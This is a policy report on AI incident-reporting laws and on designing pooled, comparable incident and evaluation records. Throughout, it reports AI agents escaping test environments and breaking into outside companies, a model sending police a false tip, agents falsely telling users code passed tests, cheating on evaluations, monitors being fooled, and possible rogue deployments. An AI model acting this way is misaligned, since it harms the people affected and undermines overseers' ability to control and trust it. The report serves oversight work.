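No law requires AI developers to contribute to a pool of incident data. US state and EU laws require them to report a few kinds of severe incident, and voluntary arrangements cover some of the rest. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), the US has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors, and every US state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. An agent that escapes from a test without hurting anyone may trigger neither rule.

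| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Confidentiality | Analysis across firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; urgent reports go to a suitable public authority | Almost entirely excluded | Exempt from public-records requests | Anonymised annual summary from January 2027 |
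| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities | Almost entirely excluded | Depends on each state's rules | New York's oversight office will publish annual reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office | Only as background to a serious incident | Officials must protect trade secrets | No specific duty |
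| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incident" involving a high-risk AI system | 2 to 15 days | National authorities, which notify the European Commission | Excluded | Officials must protect trade secrets | No specific duty |
| Federal key practices of October 2026 | Control incident | Voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA | Included | No new legal protection | No legal duty |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | A flaw, threat or dangerous capability | Continuous and voluntary | Other members | Included if they reveal one of these | Members may use the information only for safety and security | None announced |

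None of these laws would require developers A, B or C to report their invented tickets. The federal practices might prompt A to report its stray web page as a near miss, but A could decline.

### What the state laws count as an incident

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

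- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
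- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the law's definition.

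The developer files a short report giving the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to name its suppliers, so even if A, B and C all had to file reports, the state might not learn what they had in common.

The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, and it may pass them to the federal government. From January 1, 2027, it must also publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, leaving out anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. This is the closest that US law comes to pooled analysis of AI incidents, but the first summary may cover few incidents. If it covers only one or two, readers may be able to guess which developers they came from.

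A less noticed part of SB 53 may be more useful for a pool. It requires large developers to send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The office therefore regularly receives information drawn partly from evaluations, even when nothing has gone wrong. It could compare these summaries to see whether several developers rely on the same safeguard, but the law does not require this, and the summaries may lack the necessary detail.

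New York and Illinois will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. From January, a developer may therefore have to report the same incident to three states, but none of them would receive a report of an incident just below the threshold. New York is also setting up an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce its law.

### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The threshold is lower than California's because serious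 harm to one person's health can be enough, but some harm must still have occurred.

Article 73 uses the same definition for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The company that supplies the system reports to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. The EU has moved to delay the main rules for these systems, in most cases until December 2027, so authorities may receive few reports before then. Even with more reports, a fault in one model could lead to seemingly unrelated ones, such as one about a recruiter's software in Spain and another about a bank's in Poland.

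The code of practice for general-purpose models gives Article 55 most of its detail. It is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories send a first report within these periods after learning that their model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
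| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This lets them report promptly, before they know the cause. The code also calls for a root-cause analysis and any related patterns, including data on near misses. But developers report near misses this way only after a related serious incident.

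Article 55 sends reports about all the leading models to one office, so that office could look for common causes without any new reporting duty. It would need staff, comparable records and an instruction to look for them.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the rules

OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. This is a clear example of an incident that other developers would want to understand, but the laws differ on whether OpenAI had to report it.

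California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI. That is a reasonable reading of the law. No deaths or injuries are known, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The deception category is more debatable. The agents clearly defeated OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily deceiving the developer, and the state would also have to find a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois would probably reach the same conclusion under their laws.

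OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding. The code of practice names cyberattacks, which gives its signatories a stronger reason to report them than the Act alone does. The Act also largely exempts the testing of models not yet on the market, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover some laboratory incidents.

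The breach plainly fits the federal definition of a control incident, which is the broadest of the definitions. But that definition appeared three months later, and its reporting channel is the weakest because it creates no duty to report.

Other developers learned about the breach because OpenAI disclosed it publicly. OpenAI also released a technical report and let METR investigate. GovAI objects that such investigations are voluntary and limited in scope, and that the EU's rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry. If OpenAI had told only the AI Office, Anthropic might not have searched for its own break-ins.

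### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline limits only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a roughly two-month delay, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Even if Anthropic had been required to notify the police on the day it discovered the tip, they would not have learned it was false for most of the summer.

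After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, it waited a month to tell the government and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A 72-hour deadline would have made a large difference if one had applied.

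Deadlines limit how long a developer can wait to report an incident it has found, while good logs and frequent searches help it find incidents sooner. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU code's runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer that rarely searches its logs could therefore miss incidents for months and still file every report on time.

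The recipient also matters, because the Philadelphia police and another developer would need different notices. The police needed to know that the tip was false, whereas another developer would need to know how the model came to send it.

### Washington's unfinished reporting system

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists ten practices, and the last three separately cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance gives developers channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to the three agencies. It also asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause.

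A custodian would want most of this. The guidance also tells developers to create channels for outsiders to report incidents, which might have helped the hypothetical developer C when it received an email from someone puzzled about its network. But the agencies have left common severity scores for future work, so each developer sets its own severity criteria. Two developers could both follow the guidance and still disagree about which events to report.

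In September, the White House had persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. The signatories promised four layers of controls and audits. President Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as non-binding. The report says the accord supports outside auditors and safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats and unexpected model behavior.

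The accord may acquire some legal weight anyway. In a December 3 memo on how it expects companies to manage AI, the Justice Department cited the accord's expectation that they will have rigorous internal controls and quickly detect and fix problems (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). If prosecutors investigated a company that had ignored the accord, it could have to explain why. This encourages developers to look for failures, but it might also make them warier of writing down what they find.

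The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is meant to produce a more regular reporting process. In its first action, in October, it told companies to report rogue behavior and fix it immediately, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had filed visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" but did not specify a penalty.

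The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, says that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

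On November 12, Michael told the task force that he had made progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The administration has not announced a finished process. The administration's list of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks also does not make clear whether developers would report a false tip or a gap in a log.

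By then the task force had changed its approach and urged agencies to limit enforcement over cybersecurity incidents for at least 12 months, according to an anonymous official quoted by 金融界. The official said fear of punishment was discouraging companies from sharing important information. In December the administration turned this request into a presidential memo. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies have a year to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing companies' liability. According to 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, the memo covers incidents that companies aren't legally required to disclose, and companies remain responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat.

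This should make some developers more willing to report break-ins by their agents. It would do less for incidents unrelated to cybersecurity, and a memo to federal agencies cannot stop an injured person from suing.

### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement is the only arrangement in the table under which competing developers regularly exchange confidential safety information. Only four of the Forum's six members (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also signed the White House accord, so neither group includes every developer that a pool should include.

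Members may share three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities and other weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a way to bypass its safeguards.
- Threats, meaning people or methods that could give someone unauthorised access to a model or let them manipulate it.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

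The agreement also limits how recipients can use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations, detecting anomalous behavior and preparing for incidents. All nine must serve safety or security. A member may not use a rival's warning to make its own product more capable, but this would be hard to enforce because engineers cannot forget what they have learned about how a rival's model works. The Forum also designed the system to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, two obstacles for any data pool shared by competitors.

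According to the Forum, the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and helped it produce resources on preventing misuse. This is plausible because developers face many of the same attacks. But the Forum gives no examples of the improvements and no count of the exchanges, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six members contribute, how quickly a warning reaches the others, or whether members hold back their most embarrassing failures. The Forum has good reasons to keep unfixed flaws secret, but it could still publish the number of warnings, as NASA does for the alerts it issues from pilots' confidential reports.

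It is also unclear whether the agreement covers an agent that crosses a limit without being told to. The capabilities of concern include "model autonomy", so a member could share a test showing that its model can escape from a sealed environment. An actual escape might also count as a weakness that compromises the model's intended function. However, the Forum's examples of weaknesses are all ways people attack or manipulate models, and it has no separate category for what an agent does on its own. A company could probably share such an incident under an existing category, but it could also withhold the incident by saying that no category applied.

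A fault in a testing firm's network would fit the Forum's categories even less well, because it is not a weakness in anyone's model. Anthropic and OpenAI were both Forum members when Anthropic discovered the break-ins in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI heard about the problem from Irregular. The Forum would need to add suppliers and test environments to its categories to cover common causes outside the models.

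Individual developers have also started to set their own rules. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents alongside it (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Such frameworks can produce useful disclosures, but a company can change its own whenever it likes.

### How serious should an incident have to be?

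GovAI published seven proposals in September 2026 for improving the reporting laws. Two would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Two would improve the evidence by specifying which data developers must preserve and by making it easier to establish which agent was responsible for an action. A fifth would require developers to plan repairs, and would have someone check that the repairs are made and ensure that the industry learns from the incident. The last two would introduce independent investigations of sufficiently serious events and test safe harbours for candid early reports.

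With these changes, the law would cover nearly all of the summer's incidents. Better attribution would also help a custodian avoid counting one agent's attack as several unrelated events when different victims report it. Sharing the lessons of an investigation is valuable, but someone must first notice that there is something to investigate, and none of the seven headline proposals gives anyone the job of searching reports from different developers for a common cause.

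Reports of near misses would make it easier to detect failures that affect several developers. Suppose a faulty tool causes five minor events at each of six developers, and each event has a 1% chance of causing harm serious enough to report. The probability that none of the 30 events leads to a report is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. An authority needs reports from at least two developers to see a pattern across them, and the probability of getting those is about 3%. If the law covered near misses and the developers noticed them, the authority would have 30 reports from six developers.

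The Frontier Model Forum makes the industry's case for narrow reporting triggers. It argues that minor reports can bury serious ones, and that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, so their reports can't be compared. Inconsistent interpretation is a real problem, and "near miss" is more open to interpretation than "death". The federal definition depends on whether a risk was "reasonably foreseeable or imminent", which two careful engineers could easily disagree about.

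The Forum also objects that deadlines produce unreliable reports when they assume a developer has already found the cause. The EU code largely addresses this objection by having developers report in stages, and OpenAI's apology to Australia suggests that waiting for a full analysis also has drawbacks.

Its more original point is that a duty to report can discourage voluntary sharing. If telling other developers about a strange event could legally require a company to report it, the company's lawyers may advise saying nothing. Sharing does not trigger the duty to report under California's law, but a message to the Forum could still prove when a developer discovered an incident, and therefore when its 15 days to report began. A legislature that extended reporting to near misses would want to make sure that the first company to warn the others did not risk a penalty by doing so.

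The argument about volume is weaker. If AI developers had reported all of the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation in September, NASA would receive about as many aviation reports in a few months. AI reports might take longer to read, but software can do much of the sorting.

Legislators could keep the narrow trigger for urgent reports, which an official must read at once, and ask developers to report minor events in a short monthly file that an analyst can search. The industry prefers to leave minor events to voluntary sharing. This proposal would be more persuasive if the Forum published enough for outsiders to see how much its members share.

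### Incidents that no frontier developer can see

Even a law with a very broad reporting trigger would miss many incidents if it applied only to frontier developers. Matias and Zhang, of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, make this objection to New York's RAISE Act, which covers companies based on the money and computing power they use to train models. They argue that the risk from an agent depends more on how independently it acts, which tools it has and where it is deployed. A company could build a dangerous agent from a model that falls well below the threshold.

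Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a further gap. A developer can log what its model does when customers use it through the developer's own service, but it can't see what downloaded copies do on other people's computers. It could therefore comply with every reporting law and still have no incident to report. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If criminals released such a worm, the first useful records would come from its victims.

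Matias and Zhang add that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that about half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments. These figures measure tools in circulation, not incidents, but they suggest that a pool limited to six developers would miss a large share of agent use and so have a poor denominator for estimating the overall rate of agent failures.

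The omission matters particularly for correlated failures. If a thousand companies build agents on the same open-weight model, a flaw in that model could affect all of them at once. A pool should detect such shared exposure, but a pool of frontier developers would reveal the flaw only if one of them used the same model or had a similar weakness in its own.

Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the firms that deploy models. They also want to make reporting less burdensome, since the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid it. Wider reporting would bring in records that frontier developers lack. But thousands of small firms would describe their incidents with much less evidence than Anthropic can extract from 481 million transcripts, and many would not know which model was in the product they had bought. The result would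 look more like a drug regulator's database, with its missing and duplicate reports, than a confidential exchange among six companies.

A frontier pool can begin without these firms and still detect a fault at a shared testing company, but it should not present its incident rates as rates for AI agents generally. It would also need to accept reports from cloud companies, makers of agent software and victims, because a failure that starts in an open model may reach a frontier developer only after it has affected many others.

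## Making AI incident and evaluation records comparable

A law can make developers report more incidents without making the reports easier to combine. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository and found only six compatible fields: an ID number, a title, a description, a date, the system's developer and the company that deployed it. They also found it hard to judge from either database how severe an incident was. An analyst looking for a common cause most needs to know which other firms' products played a part, but neither database has a field for this.

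### A minimum incident record

A pool could probably work with nine fields. The last column shows how developer A might have described its stray web page in the invented example.

| Field | What the developer enters | Developer A's stray page |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | What the agent did, without an explanation | Loaded a web page that the test should have blocked |
| Severity | The harm done, and how far the agent exceeded its limits | No harm; read one page |
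| Model and ancestry | Exact version, and the models it came from | Internal version 7, trained further from version 5 |
| Task | What the agent was trying to do | Fix a bug in a practice program |
| Tools and permissions | What the agent was meant to have, and what it actually had | Browser; internet access meant to be off, actually on |
| Safeguards in force | Which filters and monitors were running | Activity log on, web filter off |
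| Operator | Who ran the agent | A's testing team |
| Suppliers and software | Outside firms and products, with versions and recent changes | Test-environment supplier; update installed March 3 |
| Dates | When the fault began, when the event happened and when somebody noticed | March 3 (estimated), March 4, March 4 |

The description should leave out theories about the cause, which are what kept the three invented tickets apart.

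Categories can separate related events too. In *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose two kinds of incident: attacks on an AI system, and harm from its misuse or malfunction. But if an agent follows a command hidden in a web page and deletes a customer's files, the event belongs in both. A pool should let the developer select both categories, and it needs a third for events that did no harm.

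Severity is hard to reduce to one number. An agent that breaks into a company and takes nothing may do less harm than one that accidentally deletes the only copy of a file, but the break-in is more alarming. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intentions, so scores conduct on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 places each incident within its tier. This is quick and fairly consistent, but at least seven of the incidents involve Claude Opus 4.7 itself, so a pool should also use a grader from another developer. The pool should record harm separately from both scales.

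Recording each model's ancestry could help link incidents that a search by model name would not connect, such as Anthropic's four incidents in Irregular's tests. It might also have explained why the Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues studied gave the same wrong answers so consistently. Developers will be reluctant to describe unreleased models, but they could use code names, as METR does internally, as long as each developer always uses the same name for the same model.

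The permissions field needs two entries, one for the permissions the developer intended and one for the permissions actually in effect. In the Irregular tests, a developer that copied the intended settings into its report would have written "no internet access", and the fault would not have appeared in the record.

### Sorting by harm and sorting by supplier

A supplier field would have grouped the four developers' reports of the Irregular break-ins, and a harm field probably wouldn't have.

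| Developer | What a harm field might contain | Supplier of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Break-ins; harmful software ran on 15 real systems | Irregular |
| OpenAI | Break-in at a real website | Irregular |
| Meta | Information accessed and a website's database changed | Irregular |
| Google | Break-ins at three companies; reportedly nothing taken | Irregular |

Under the OECD's harm types, Meta's changed database and Anthropic's harmful software would probably both count as damage to property. Google's break-ins might go under "other", or count as a hazard rather than an incident. A search for property damage would also return many unrelated events, such as robotaxi crashes.

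The supplier field should identify each firm by a permanent ID number, like those banks have, because firms change their names (Irregular was called Pattern Labs until 2025). A full list of software would be useless for sorting reports, because nearly every developer uses the same programming languages and operating systems. It would be more practical to ask which firms supplied the test environment, hosting, monitoring, data and agent software, and what had changed in the previous month. A popular supplier will still appear in many reports because it has many customers, so analysts have to compare shares of reports, as drug regulators do.

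### What the existing templates leave out

The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025, and Sidhu and colleagues proposed a template in 2026. Neither format has a dedicated field for suppliers.

| Field | OECD framework | Sidhu and colleagues' template |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Required, from "hazard" to "disaster" | No overall grade; covers types of harm, numbers affected and economic damage |
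| Model version | Optional | Required |
| Ancestry | None | None |
| Task | Optional | Intended use required, actual use optional |
| Tools and permissions | Level of autonomy, optional | Free text, optional |
| Safeguards in force | None, only actions taken afterwards | Free text, optional |
| Suppliers | None | None |
| Date of occurrence | Optional | Required, but may be "unknown" |
| Date of detection | None | Required, but may be "unknown" |

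*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes how the OECD chose the 29 fields in its framework. The OECD started with 88 candidates from four existing systems, including a portal for product recalls, kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four, and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 are compulsory: the title, the description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A report can therefore be complete without identifying the AI system or its developer, or giving the date.

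This makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a victim may not know which model was behind the product that caused the harm. It would be a poor choice for a pool of developers, who do know. Perset and colleagues allow for this by letting authorities make more fields compulsory. Their framework also has an optional field for the steps to reproduce an incident. A custodian would find these steps useful for reruns, but may want them to stay with the developer at first for security reasons.

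The template from Sidhu and colleagues is closer to what a pool needs. Reporters using it are meant to describe what the system did, avoid causal explanations, and mark dates as known, estimated or unknown. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that the European Commission's form uses an "end date" without defining it, so one firm could give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

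Software could search the "deployment configuration" text in this template for Irregular's name, but would find it only if the person filling in the form had thought the supplier was relevant and mentioned it. The engineers at A, B and C had no reason to think it was relevant. The Financial Stability Board's format for banks is better on this point, because a firm's final report should state whether the incident began at a supplier.

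Any fixed list of categories will also become outdated. A list of AI technologies written before 2017, when researchers invented the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". A custodian can add categories as models change, but it should keep the original descriptions so that it can reclassify old records. Otherwise, an existing problem will appear to have started when its category was added.

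### One event, several reports

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.7's four attacks on one company as a single incident, but another developer might reasonably have counted four. Irregular described all the events, which involved several developers, as one issue. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should be counted once or each time it occurs.

A pool can count reports, events and faults separately instead of choosing one. Suppose a faulty test environment lets agents escape in a total of 20 runs at three developers. The developers report all 20 escapes, the tester reports the same 20, and five of the companies that the agents reached report one each. The custodian then has 45 reports of 20 events caused by one fault. The number of events is the right one for calculating a rate, and the number of faults shows how many problems need fixing. The number of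 reports mostly reflects how many parties noticed the events and reported them.

Each record needs one ID that links it to other reports of the same event and another that links it to events with the same suspected fault. The template from Sidhu and colleagues has an ID that connects a reporter's first, follow-up and final reports, but nothing that connects a developer's report to a victim's report of the same event. The custodian should be able to change the fault ID, since early guesses about causes are often wrong.

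Linking duplicate reports is better than deleting them, because different witnesses know different things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of reports to the FAA about aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had also submitted. In the AI case, the victim knows what the agent damaged, the developer has the agent's reasoning, and the tester knows how the network was set up.

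Some failures recur too often to report each instance separately. If an agent falsely tells users 8,000 times that its code has passed a test, the developer could file one record that gives the total, the first and last dates, the number of runs the developer searched and a random sample of transcripts. The sample should be random because a developer choosing its own examples may pick unusually mild or vivid ones.

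### Rates and denominators

Suppose developer D reports 300 incidents in 1,000,000 agent runs, and developer E reports 60 in 100,000. D has five times as many incidents as E but half the rate, with three per 10,000 runs compared with E's six.

But a run can last a minute or a day. If D's runs take ten minutes on average and E's take two hours, D's agents worked for about 167,000 hours and E's for 200,000. D then has 1.8 incidents per 1,000 hours and E has 0.3, so D's rate is six times E's. Runs are the better denominator if most failures happen when an agent starts a task, and hours are better if the risk builds up as it works. A pool should collect both, along with the number of runs in which the agent could have caused the kind of incident being counted.

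A record of zero incidents should also include the number of runs. A developer with no escapes in 1,000 runs could still have a true escape rate of up to about 0.3%, the highest rate at which a clean record would occur at least 5% of the time. With no escapes in 100,000 runs, that limit falls to about 0.003%.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

The best-known total for AI incidents, the tens of thousands that Mills reported in September 2026, shows how little a raw count reveals. The sources for that figure defined incidents broadly, as cases in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including successful and unsuccessful attempts to get around safeguards, in internal tests and in the real world. In some of the tests, the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

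The sources were just as vague about the number of test runs, saying that companies conduct hundreds of thousands or more. If there were 30,000 incidents in 300,000 runs, one run in ten went wrong. If there were 30 million runs, the rate was one in a thousand. The higher rate would be a crisis and the lower one might not be, depending on what the models did. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

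The mix of tests can affect incident rates more than differences between models do. In one set of Anthropic's tests, where the task was impossible to solve without escaping the test environment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. Suppose two developers have identical models that try to escape in 1.5% of such adversarial runs and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and each developer performs a million runs.

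| | Adversarial runs | Ordinary runs | Escape attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer F | 10,000 | 990,000 | 150 + 99 = 249 |
| Developer G | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,500 + 90 = 1,590 |

G's incident count and overall incident rate are both more than six times as high, only because it runs more difficult tests. If the pool published these figures, every developer would have a reason to run fewer difficult tests. Reporting the two kinds of run separately removes the difference.

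Better monitoring has the same effect. A developer with 1,000 incidents that detects 90% of them would report 900, while one with 3,000 that detects 20% would report only 600 and look safer. This is a realistic worry because METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises an assessment of four developers, found that their monitoring varied in quality.

METR's own catalogue is also lopsided. Of its 24 incidents from public sources, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic published more cases in enough detail for METR to include, so the counts don't show whose models misbehave more often.

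A custodian can correct for differences in monitoring if it knows what share of incidents each developer detects. One way to estimate that share is to plant artificial incidents and count how many the monitors catch. METR did something similar at Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent several weeks playing the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If a developer catches 20% of planted incidents and reports 600 real ones, the best estimate of the true number is 3,000, provided the planted incidents are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

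Another method, which ecologists use to count wild animals, is to search the same logs twice with different tools. If one search finds n₁ incidents, the other finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. With 80 and 60 incidents and 48 in common, the estimate is 100. The two searches together found 92 distinct incidents, so they missed about eight. The formula assumes that the searches miss incidents independently. Two AI monitors may well miss the same incidents, in which case the true total is higher than the estimate.

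### Why equal scores may not mean equal conduct

Evaluation data seem easier to compare than incident data, since the tester chooses the task and knows how many times the model attempted it. But a score depends on the whole test as well as the model.

A model's evaluation score depends partly on how much effort the test allows. If a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.8^k. That is 67% for five attempts and 89% for ten. Two developers could therefore report 20% and 89% for the same model if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten. More time, more computing power for reasoning and better tools can also raise a score.

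Anthropic's reruns of the Irregular break-ins showed that small changes in what a model is told can affect its conduct as well as its ability. Safeguards also affect results, because testing a model with its filters off shows what the model would do, rather than what a user could get it to do with the filters on. A pool should include both kinds of result but record them separately.

Whoever compares the records also has to decide what counts as success. Suppose two models each face 100 factual questions. The first gets 40 right and 10 wrong and declines to answer the other 50. The second gets 60 right and 30 wrong and declines 10. The second model gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, so which model looks better depends on which of the two the score counts.

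Scoring only the result can also reward bad conduct. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating. A scorer that checked only whether the program passed its tests could have counted many of these as successes. Even when a test measures conduct, the failure rate alone can leave out severity. If two models each leave the permitted area in 2% of runs, but one reads a stray page and tells the user while the other breaks into a server and hides it, the second is more worrying.

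A pool should store evaluation results with the exact model version, prompt, tools, number of attempts, time and compute limits, safeguards, and scoring method. It should also keep the transcripts, or be able to request them, so that analysts can rescore old runs when a better scoring method is developed.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its own models' safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

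OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the developer's rules when a user's request conflicted with them, but were easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into breaking those rules. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes, so the ranking depends on how the scoring weighs mistakes against refusals, as in the example above.

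Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most of its simulated scenarios, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 was somewhat prone to flattering users or agreeing with them too much. Pooling data is meant to reveal shared weaknesses like this one. OpenAI already knew that GPT-4o flattered people, but its own records could not have shown that a competitor's models did too.

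The exercise was less useful for ranking the two companies. OpenAI said it had not aimed for exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models much better and had different access to the other's. A test that a developer has refined on its own models may also miss the ways another developer's models fail. Still, each company could see how both sets of models performed on the same test, which is more than two separate safety reports would have provided.

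### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have worked on the more basic problem of getting the same result twice. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, and found that small differences in method could change the results.

Nine governments and the EU's AI Office, or bodies acting for them, have since taken part in various combinations. In a second exercise, led by Singapore, the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI model that scored the answers, judged against human reviewers, also varied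 in these ways. If a pool used one AI scorer for every language, the scorer's errors could therefore look like differences between models.

A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The institutes were mainly trying to learn how to run such tests consistently, and were less concerned with how well each model did. That was probably the right priority, but it means the exercises provide little evidence of how often different developers' agents fail in the same way.

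### METR's combined assessment

METR has come closest to pooling several developers' non-public data. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says each company received a private report and that METR also published a joint report of more than 300 pages.

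METR had access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to confidential information, such as how the companies used the models internally. Its evidence on capabilities included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

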